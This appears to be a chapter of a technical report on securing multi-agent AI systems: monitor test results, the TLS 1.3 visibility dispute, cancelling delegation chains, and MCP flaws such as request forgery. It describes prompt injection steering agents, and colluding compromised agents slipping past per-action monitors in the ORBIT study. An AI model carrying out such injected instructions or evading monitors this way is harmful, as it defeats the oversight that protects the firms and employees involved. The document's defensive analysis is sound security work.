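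The third row assumes that 2% of messages concern payments, personal data or irreversible actions, and that these include 8 of the 10 malicious messages. Examining only these messages saves nearly as much work and doesn't require a better monitor, but it misses the other two malicious messages. An injected instruction that is only spreading would usually be among the unexamined messages, so the company might have people review the risky actions and leave the rest to automatic filters, whose mistakes do less harm.

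### How monitors have performed in tests

Researchers have measured much higher error rates than those above. Gosmar and Dahl built a monitor for a travel-planning system with three agents, which handled the itinerary, research and vendor offers. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks such as injected instructions, data theft and false identities. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately difficult, including quotations of attacks and authorised exports of data.

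| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed text patterns | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B plus patterns and a check on behaviour | 83.8% | 16.8% |

Gemma 4 caught all 180 of the easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. The fixed patterns caught none of the attacks rated medium or hard. Adding the patterns to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and produced 27 more false alarms, so a second detector doesn't always help. It worked better to let the two most precise patterns flag messages by themselves and send everything else to the model. This gave the same results as the model alone, but the model had 89 fewer messages to process.

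Qwen3 scored poorly largely because its alarm thresholds were too high. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose lower thresholds and tested Qwen3 on the other half, where the share of attacks caught rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A firm that leaves a monitor's default settings unchanged may therefore miss many attacks that the monitor could catch.

At Gemma 4's rates, the company with a million messages would get about 114,000 false alarms a day and catch eight attacks. Real traffic would contain fewer tricky messages than the test did, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but not by enough to make the monitor usable on every message. Gemma 4 is also slow, averaging 9.47 seconds per message on a laptop. That is acceptable for a monitor that reads copies of messages, but not for one that must check each message before delivery. Checking a million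 messages a day would take about 110 such laptops running around the clock. The extra network step adds negligible delay by comparison, since Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement of about 7 milliseconds per handover in a similar system.

They also tried a simple behavioural check on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. It looked for bursts of messages, repeated probing and odd message lengths, and it caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations. But it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Rules that count task states may make the same mistake, because an employee who changes the dates of a trip three times can produce a count similar to that of an attacker who keeps trying.

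*LumiMAS* (2025) describes a monitoring system that uses normal behaviour as its baseline. Its developers first logged more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application they examined. Their attacks included a web page that led an agent through one deceptive link after another until it exhausted the system, a loop that is easy to see in a log. The attackers studied in *Who's the Mole?* (2025) are harder to find because they hide their intentions while gradually making a group's work worse. A hotel that states false refund terms in an otherwise normal message would be even harder to detect.

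*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison, testing the same defences against different threats. In one set of tests, several agents fixed bugs in the same software project while a compromised agent, or a pair of agents working together, tried to sabotage it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The columns may involve different models, so results are best compared within each column.

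| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model for untrusted text | 48% | 24% |

A monitor running on GPT-5 Nano, a small model, stopped most attacks by a compromised GPT-5.4 agent. It made no difference against two colluding agents, and none of the variation in the results for colluding agents is statistically significant. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The guardian's result is more discouraging, because it had a memory and still did no better. Access to the whole chain is evidently not enough if the monitor can't identify which actions belong together.

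The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, yet the agents completed about as many tasks as before, since a blocked agent simply tried again. When the researchers raised the threshold until the false alarms disappeared, the compromised agent's success rate went back up to 30%. So the price of a false alarm depends on what it triggers. A thousand automatic retries a day cost a company very little, whereas a thousand alerts for people to read cost it ten salaries. (An attacker can also retry, of course.)

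Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks followed fixed templates, which probably makes the defences look better than they are. Injection classifiers did much worse once attackers could adapt to them, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise of monitors. Results also depended heavily on the model. In a separate web browser test, single agents with no defences carried out between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 27% (Llama 70B) of harmful requests.

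### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Because monitors learn so little from outside a conversation, protocol designers may want to build access for them into the protocol. Internet engineers argued for years about whether to do this in TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses.

In older versions of TLS, a browser could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-term public key and send it. Anyone with the server's private key could recover the secret and decrypt the whole connection, even from a recording made years earlier. Banks deliberately gave copies of their private keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted copies of the traffic inside the banks' data centres without slowing the original traffic.

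TLS 1.3 removed that method and kept only methods with forward secrecy, which means that stealing a server's long-term key doesn't unlock past connections. The usual one is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its classic form:

1. Both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*.
2. The client picks a random number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*. The server picks a random *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*.
3. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, from which they derive the encryption keys.
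4. Both discard *a* and *b*. Someone who recorded the exchange can't feasibly compute *gᵃᵇ* mod *p* without one of them.

The political background was Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the NSA. According to CyberScoop, the IETF decided in 2014 to make forward secrecy part of TLS 1.3. It had published its general position that May in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Farrell and Tschofenig (2014). They define pervasive monitoring as indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance of what people send, or of data about it such as headers and timing. They call it an attack because it defeats the intentions of the people communicating, whatever the motive. Their central, technical argument is that a spy agency, a company and a criminal would all use the same techniques, so a protocol can't keep out the worst of them while letting in the others.

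The document is less absolute than its title. It accepts that operators have to manage their networks and that spam filters have to read mail, and it says that making networks unmanageable is unacceptable. It also mentions Certificate Transparency as a kind of monitoring that helps expose surveillance.

Kennedy (2016) objected late to the new standard in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, sent to the IETF's TLS group on 22 September 2016, and asked the group to delay it. Kennedy wrote for BITS, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. These companies decrypted their own traffic to detect intruders, malware, leaks and fraud, and to trace faults through many layers of systems. The law also required them to keep the communications of certain employees, such as brokers, for possible investigations. Kennedy argued that the alternatives were worse. Monitoring at endpoints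 meant keeping software working on every machine, including those held by supervised employees who might want to evade it. Exporting the temporary keys didn't scale on busy servers, and proxies that decrypted and re-encrypted the traffic added delay and could break.

Kenny Paterson (2016), a cryptographer, answered that his view was "no", because the group was trying to build a more secure Internet. He added that the old method had been removed from the draft about a dozen versions earlier.

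Some participants then proposed a workaround, in which the server would use the same *b* for every connection and give monitoring devices a copy. IETF groups gauge opinion by humming, and at a meeting in July 2017 the chairs asked people to hum if they wanted to work on visibility inside data centres. Russ Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split. That October, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed a more open version, in which the client and the server would both have to agree explicitly before a third party got access.

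The group discussed this proposal in March 2018, and the IETF minutes (2018) record the main objections. The client would agree to share the connection without being able to know who received the keys. Governments could order operators to hand over keys, and an intruder who reached the monitoring system could steal all the traffic passing through the network. One participant thought the only remedy was to tell the client who every listener was, which would complicate the design. Supporters replied that fraud detection and troubleshooting needed decrypted traffic and that some clients, such as payment terminals, were outside the data centre. The meeting ended with no consensus to adopt the proposal.

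Supporters of decryption had more success at ETSI, a European standards organisation, which announced "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, in November 2018 (ETSI, 2018). It used a fixed server key, much like the earlier workaround. ETSI argued that eTLS was for cases where one organisation controls both ends of a connection, that it would keep companies from staying on older, weaker versions of TLS, and that users could learn of the access from information in the certificate. In a liaison statement (IETF, 2018), the two IETF security directors objected to the name, which suggested a connection with the real TLS, and to the fixed key, which broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3. They also noted that ordinary TLS 1.3 clients could connect to such a server without modification. A client that didn't check the certificate for this information would therefore not detect the difference.

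ETSI changed the name to Enterprise Transport Security. The EFF, a digital rights group, still called the protocol "snake oil" because companies might deliberately or accidentally use it on public websites and expose their visitors' traffic. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) records that a public database of security flaws listed the protocol's lack of forward secrecy as a vulnerability in February 2019.

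The banks still had a real problem after the argument ended. NIST's *Now Available* announced a final guide for companies that want to inspect TLS 1.3 traffic in their own data centres. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), who wrote the guide, include staff of JP Morgan Chase and US Bank. According to the record for *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), the methods it covers include keys with a limited lifetime and "break and inspect", in which a device ends one encrypted connection, reads the contents and opens another. The companies got a way to inspect their traffic without weakening the standard for everyone else, though the guide appeared nine years after their first letter.

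### Endpoints or built-in access for agents

A2A could give overseers built-in access by requiring every agent to send a copy of its messages to a supervisory address. The employee's firm would then have known what B had asked C for, and might have stopped the suite booking. But whoever ran that address would also learn the hotel's prices, the agency's client list and the travel plans of every other firm's employees. The objections to the TLS proposals largely apply here too. A government could demand the copies, a thief would need to break into only one place, and a platform company that ran the service could use it to study its competitors.

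Monitoring at the endpoints avoids this concentration, because each organisation reads only what its own agents send and receive. The EFF preferred this approach for banks too. Companies that control their servers can log data there and leave out what they should never keep, such as passwords. In a technical draft, Andreasen concedes that inspection proxies can weaken security and privacy but considers endpoint-only solutions too narrow in some real cases. For agents, the best reason to agree with Andreasen is Kennedy's point about the supervised employee. If A has obeyed an injected instruction, it is like an employee who wants to evade supervision, so its own account of events isn't reliable.

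A gateway in the firm's own network seems the best compromise. It decrypts and inspects traffic ("break and inspect") on connections that the firm is already a party to, so A2A needs no backdoor and the agency's traffic with the hotel stays private. A monitor beside Agent A can add the agent's reasoning, which the gateway cannot see. The firm still cannot directly observe the second A2A hop, and signed quotations that B passes on under its contract would fill only part of that gap.

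The proposal by Housley and Droms could be a reasonable model for regulated activities such as securities trading, where a supervisor may need to see more, if it named every party that can read the messages. Both agents would have to agree, and either could refuse the job. The protocol could also carry more facts that don't reveal the conversation, such as a declared action and a trace identifier. These facts also need some care, because Farrell and Tschofenig include data of this kind in their definition of surveillance. A gateway's operator who sees the tool name `book_clinic_visit` in a header learns about an employee's health without reading the message body.

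The firm's own monitor can also harm employees' privacy, because its logs would show who asked about hotels near a competitor's office or a fertility clinic, and a curious manager could search them. The firm can make this less likely by storing readable text only for flagged messages, keeping reviewers separate from the employees' managers, and recording every search the reviewers make. It should also assume that attackers will write messages to manipulate the monitor. A monitor that uses a language model reads every hostile message in the company, so it should have no tools, no memory that a message could alter, and no output except a score and a reason for the reviewer.

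## Stopping a running chain and repairing a flawed protocol

Suppose the firm's gateway flags a message in which Agent A, following an injected instruction, asks Agent B for four rooms instead of one. The reviewer wants to stop the whole chain, but the firm controls only Agent A. Agents B and C belong to other companies and may already be working.

### What cancelling a task does

A2A lets a client ask a remote agent to cancel a specific task. The agent tries to stop the task and returns its new status. The specification doesn't guarantee cancellation, and the agent can reply that it can't cancel the task, for example because the task has already ended.

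A's cancellation request covers only the task that B created for A. C's work is a separate task, which B opened as C's client. A doesn't know that task's identifier, and C should refuse a request from A anyway, because the task belongs to B. A therefore depends on B to cancel C's task, but A2A doesn't require B to do so. B can truthfully report its own task as "canceled" while C still charges for four rooms. MCP's Tasks extension has a similar command, `tasks/cancel`, which Model Context Protocol lists as one of three that a client uses to manage a long job. It also goes only to the server that holds the task.

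Cancelling a task also doesn't cancel bookings already made. If C finishes a second before the cancellation request arrives, the firm has four rooms booked, and B must open a new task to cancel three of them.

### Access that continues after revocation

The firm could instead revoke the token that A uses with B, but this may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. B could check every token with the issuer, but this would add a call each time. Using tokens that expire after 15 minutes would limit the delay with fewer extra calls.

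The connection B uses to stream updates to A can stay open after A's token expires, because the whole stream is one request and B checks the credentials when that request arrives. A2A doesn't require B to check them again, which is why Lotfi and colleagues list leakage after revocation among their 11 flaws. An intruder who opened a stream with A's stolen token could keep reading about the employee's trip until the task ended or the connection dropped. Lotfi and colleagues don't work through such an attack. The remedy seems simple, since B could close each stream when its token expires and require a new login to reopen it.

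Tool credentials can also linger in a running program. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, advises developers to fetch a credential when a call needs it rather than when the server starts, because a token in a running program's memory "can't be meaningfully revoked". This is a slight overstatement, since a service that checks with the issuer would still reject a revoked token. But the operator may have to restart the program to be sure that it has stopped using the old token.

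### Agents that wait forever

A chain can also get stuck in what Lotfi and colleagues call circular delegation deadlock. Suppose C asks a loyalty scheme's agent whether the traveller gets a discount, and that agent asks B to confirm the booking first. B can't confirm until C answers. Each of the three is waiting for another, but each task has a valid status and no agent can see the whole circle.

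If the agents pass on a trace identifier, B can notice that the new request belongs to a job it is already waiting for, but this fails if one of them starts a new trace. Internet packets have a cruder safeguard, a counter that every router lowers by one. The router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. A similar counter in A2A messages would end any chain longer than, say, ten hops, without needing to identify anyone.

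A2A also sets no limit on how long a task may stay paused, which Lotfi and colleagues count as a separate flaw. An attacker could open thousands of tasks and never answer the remote agent's questions, forcing it to keep all the tasks in storage. Developers can add their own time limits, but if each agent sets its limit separately, one agent can keep working after the agent that hired it has given up. Suppose every agent gives up after 60 minutes. A hires B at 12:00, and B hires C at 12:10. A gives up at 13:00, but B keeps waiting until 13:10, so C could book a room at 13:05 for a trip that A has already abandoned. If A sent a deadline of 13:00 with the job and every agent passed it on, C could stop then too. The deadline has to suit the job, because an employee who gets a question at midnight may reasonably answer it at nine in the morning.

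### A shutdown order for the conference trip

The firm could stop the four-room booking in this order:

1. Block new calls. The gateway refuses everything A sends, so that A can't start another job while people are ending this one.
2. Revoke credentials. The payment service withdraws the trip's spending authority, which works at once because it checks every charge itself. The firm's authorisation server revokes the trip's tokens and issues no more.
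3. Cancel downstream tasks. The firm cancels B's task and asks the agency to cancel C's.
4. Confirm. The firm checks the status of B's task, asks the agency for proof that C has stopped, and compares both with the payment log. It treats any agent that doesn't answer as still running.
5. Undo what can be undone, starting with the latest step. The hotel releases the refundable rooms, and then the airline refunds what it can. Nobody can take back a copy of a passport.

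If the firm revokes credentials before cancelling tasks, an agent that ignores the cancellation can't spend more. But if it revokes every credential, nobody can log in to B to cancel anything. The firm therefore needs one spare login that can only read and cancel A's tasks. A person or a simple program should hold that login, because A may still be following the attacker's instruction.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how Mittwald, a German web host, shut down its MCP server after an attack. On 27 October 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in the server and read the session tokens of customers who had connected AI assistants. Each token gave access to every project its customer could reach, without a password or second factor. Mittwald noticed on 4 November, and that day its staff locked the attacker's first account and switched off the MCP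 server. The next day they blocked the affected projects, paused new sign-ups and disabled customer logins. They also revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. By 6 November they had examined 56 compromised projects and found no further activity, and they restored access on 7 November.

Locking one account would not have been enough, since the attacker had registered several and held other people's tokens. Customers' websites mostly stayed online because Mittwald could switch off agents' access separately from everything else. Nobody noticed the attacker for eight days, and containment then took about two more. Mittwald also had an advantage over everyone in the conference trip because it owned the server, the tokens and the login system.

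### One flaw in five organisations

Switching off a server doesn't repair it, and the same flaw may exist in servers that other organisations run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP software. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all five flaws.

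Server-side request forgery is another confused-deputy attack, in which an outsider gets a server to send a web request that the outsider couldn't send. Suppose the travel agency's MCP server has a tool that fetches hotels' web pages, and B's model supplies the address. An injected instruction leads the model to supply the address of the agency's payroll system instead. The firewall would block a request from the outsider, but this one comes from a machine inside the network, so the payroll system answers it.

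Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to company data. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains the cause. The toolbox cleaned up what users typed, but its web client then followed redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted path could start at a permitted site and end at an internal one. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10 and coded it as having no known public exploit or attack.

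Google's repair compares addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects. At JPMorgan, a server for searching documentation had one tool that checked each domain against a list before fetching content and another that fetched any address it received. Weaviate now restricts one module's settings to Google's own servers.

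Google's advisory confirms the Google case and credits Mohiuddin. The details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate repairs come from Mohiuddin's account, as does the statement that reports on five US federal government MCP servers are still unresolved. One of these servers handles claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of the reports may describe harmless problems.

### A fault in MCP or careless programming

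Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams sharing no code or owner would all produce it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft for the IETF, argues that an MCP server trusts the values in a tool call because it assumes that an authorised application has vetted them. But a language model chose those values, and anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence them. The draft attributes the problem to MCP's lack of binding security requirements.

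*Otto Support*, by the security company Bishop Fox, describes request forgery in MCP servers as an old web vulnerability "in new packaging". In 2019, long before MCP existed, an intruder used it to take the data of about 100 million Capital One customers.

The five repairs don't settle the argument, because unrelated teams would make the same mistake under either view. To decide between the two, someone would have to compare MCP servers with ordinary web services that also fetch addresses, and Mohiuddin's five cases don't include that comparison. The JPMorgan case suggests carelessness. Its developers had adapted an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so they added the flaw themselves, and their other tool had the right check. Still, the draft identifies a new risk, which is that an attacker may no longer need a way to call the vulnerable tool, because a sentence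 in a hotel listing may be enough.

The draft also overstates its case against the specification, which has had binding login rules since 2025. The draft proposes that a server check the actual network address at the moment it connects, refuse redirects by default, and run where the operating system limits what it can reach. These rules are sensible whatever the cause. The draft was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

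Some press coverage gave a misleading impression of the repairs. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP's trusted links"; Antipov, 2026) combines the Google flaw with protocol pivoting, Mohiuddin's name for attacks that cross from one protocol to another. But the repairs Stanciuc describes all concern how a single server handles addresses. None of them changes whether one agent trusts another, and the IETF draft leaves pivoting for "further analysis". A firm that installs Google's version 1.5.0 fixes the flaw in its toolbox but remains as exposed to injected instructions as before.

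### The dispute over MCP's local transport

An application can connect to an MCP server over the web, or start the server as a program on the same machine and exchange text with it directly. Developers call the local method STDIO, short for standard input and output. The application starts the program by running a command from its configuration.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this as a critical flaw in MCP. According to the company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, anyone who can change the configuration can run any command on the machine. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that the command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and that the application reports an error only after the command has run. OX ran commands on six live platforms. In the coding tool Windsurf, an injected instruction could change the configuration without the user clicking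 anything. OX also got a harmless test server accepted by 9 of 11 MCP registries.

OX asked Anthropic to change the official software kits, either by letting them start only programs declared in a manifest or by adding a list of permitted commands. It argued that either change would protect every product built on the kits. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected and saying that developers are responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. It then added a warning about local servers to its security policy.

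Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the flaw looks more like an application's failure to check its input than a bug in the protocol. This seems right, since a feature for starting programs has to run commands, and the products at fault let strangers write those commands. But Curran also pointed out that if the repair is left to developers, it has to be made at thousands of separate points, so mistakes "will persist for years".

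One of OX's own findings shows that a list of permitted commands wouldn't have fully solved the problem. The product Upsonic already had such a list, and OX got around it through the arguments of a permitted command that can download and run other programs. Manifests would be stricter but would presumably break many existing set-ups. OX's estimates of the danger also need some caution, because 150 million is its count of downloads, 200,000 is its upper limit for vulnerable servers, and it sells protection against the problem.

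Repairs have since proceeded product by product. Of the ten entries on OX's original list, three were patched, six were only reported and one had a warning. One of the patched products was the model gateway LiteLLM, fixed in version 1.83.7 according to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*. On 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the first MCP flaw on that list. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) traces it to a fallback that used an empty login record in place of a real one, so the authentication check accepted requests it should have refused.

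Langflow, another product in which OX found critical flaws, was only partly repaired. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes IBM's bulletin of 28 October about an automatic login that gave any visitor an administrator's session. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens but left the automatic login open. None of the main changes the MCP project announced for its July revision restricts which commands a local server's configuration may run.

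### How fixes reach deployments

The July revision makes it easier to retire old versions. Because each request now includes its version, an operator can count how many customers still use an old one before turning it off. Kale reports that all four top-tier official software kits supported the revision by the end of the first day.

The servers built with those kits change more slowly, and the login rules have changed in every revision since MCP's launch. Dhamsania sets out the history:

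| Version of MCP | Login rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers decide |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | A client must say which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself with a document at a web address |
| July 2026 | An older way of registering clients is deprecated; clients must check which login server replied |

Dhamsania expects that servers from the first year still rely on assumptions that the specification has dropped. Google's toolbox had a flaw of this kind. According to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-9739*, it affected only people who connected under the November 2024 version of the specification, because the code for that version still had a permissive setting.

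MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so the old registration method should remain valid until at least July 2027. Operators need that time, and a firm that expects its software to break at every update will delay updates. But attackers can use the time too, and the maintainers mention no shorter period in their announcement for features that turn out to be unsafe.

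Installing an update doesn't always turn the protection on. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* describes another flaw in Google's toolbox, with a severity of 9.4. The developers added a setting that restricts which hosts the server accepts, but it allows all hosts by default so that existing installations keep working. An operator who misses the start-up warning remains exposed after updating. Operators may also never hear of a fix. In *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, Barnes (2026) notes that two September repairs had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw, so scanners that search by number could miss them.

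Several companies have counted exposed or vulnerable servers:

- CloudSEK, a security company, cites a search by Knostic that found 1,862 MCP servers open to the Internet. Knostic checked 119 by hand, and all of them showed their list of tools without a login.
- It also cites BlueRock Security, which analysed more than 7,000 servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to request forgery.
- Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports verified flaws in 118 servers, an average of about two each.

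All these figures concern MCP, and none measures how many servers run an outdated version or how quickly operators install fixes. Companies that sell security products also have a reason to publish large numbers. Even so, BlueRock's share suggests that Mohiuddin's five cases are not unusual.

An operator who fixes request forgery is protected immediately, even if no one else fixes it. The same applies to a flaw in MCP's official Python SDK that let a malicious server steal login credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) lists fixed versions in both the 1.x and 2.x lines, so developers could get the fix without moving to 2.x. A delegation chain is harder to repair because every agent in it needs the fix. If 90% of operators have installed it, independently of one another, the chance that all three agents in the conference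 trip have it is 0.9³, or about 73%. DNSSEC and RPKI spread slowly for a similar reason.

### From the Morris worm to agents

During repairs on this scale, someone has to tell operators what is happening. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the Internet. By a rough estimate it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Within a day or so, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and couldn't receive the emails that explained the fix.

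Later that month the US defence research agency DARPA funded a permanent contact point at Carnegie Mellon University, the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It collected reports, put researchers in touch with software makers and sent out warnings. Several such teams formed an international forum in 1990, and many countries now have their own teams.

This system already handles flaws in agent software. Google's request forgery flaw got a CVE number and an entry in the US database on 30 July 2026, and Spain's national team relayed it the next day in *CVE-2026-14540* (INCIBE, 2026). The OECD runs a monitor that records AI incidents. A June 2025 entry, *Widespread Vulnerabilities in AI MCP Servers Expose Organizations to Security Risks* (OECD, 2025), counted misconfigured servers as an incident, partly because of what attackers could do with them. These records are useful for research,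 but they don't help anyone stop an attack that is under way.

Responsibility for an instruction spreading through the agents of fifty companies would be harder to assign. The instruction might not exploit any catalogued flaw, and the companies might all be running current software. No organization appears to be responsible for warning them, collecting their logs and telling them when it is safe to reconnect. The Agentic AI Foundation could alert developers and correct the specifications, but it doesn't run the agents. A large cloud platform could block a hostile agent within minutes, but only for its own customers. National teams have the contacts and experience, so they are probably the best candidates for the job, with the foundation supplying technical advice.

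Whoever takes the job will need to know whom to call, but none of the 14 fields in an A2A agent card is for a security contact. Websites have had a standard for this since 2022, a file called `security.txt` at a fixed address, and the travel agency could publish one today without any change to A2A. The firm, the agency and the hotel should also exchange emergency phone numbers. If they have blocked their agents' traffic, the way many sites cut their connections in 1988, they can't use A2A to tell one another when it is safe to restart.
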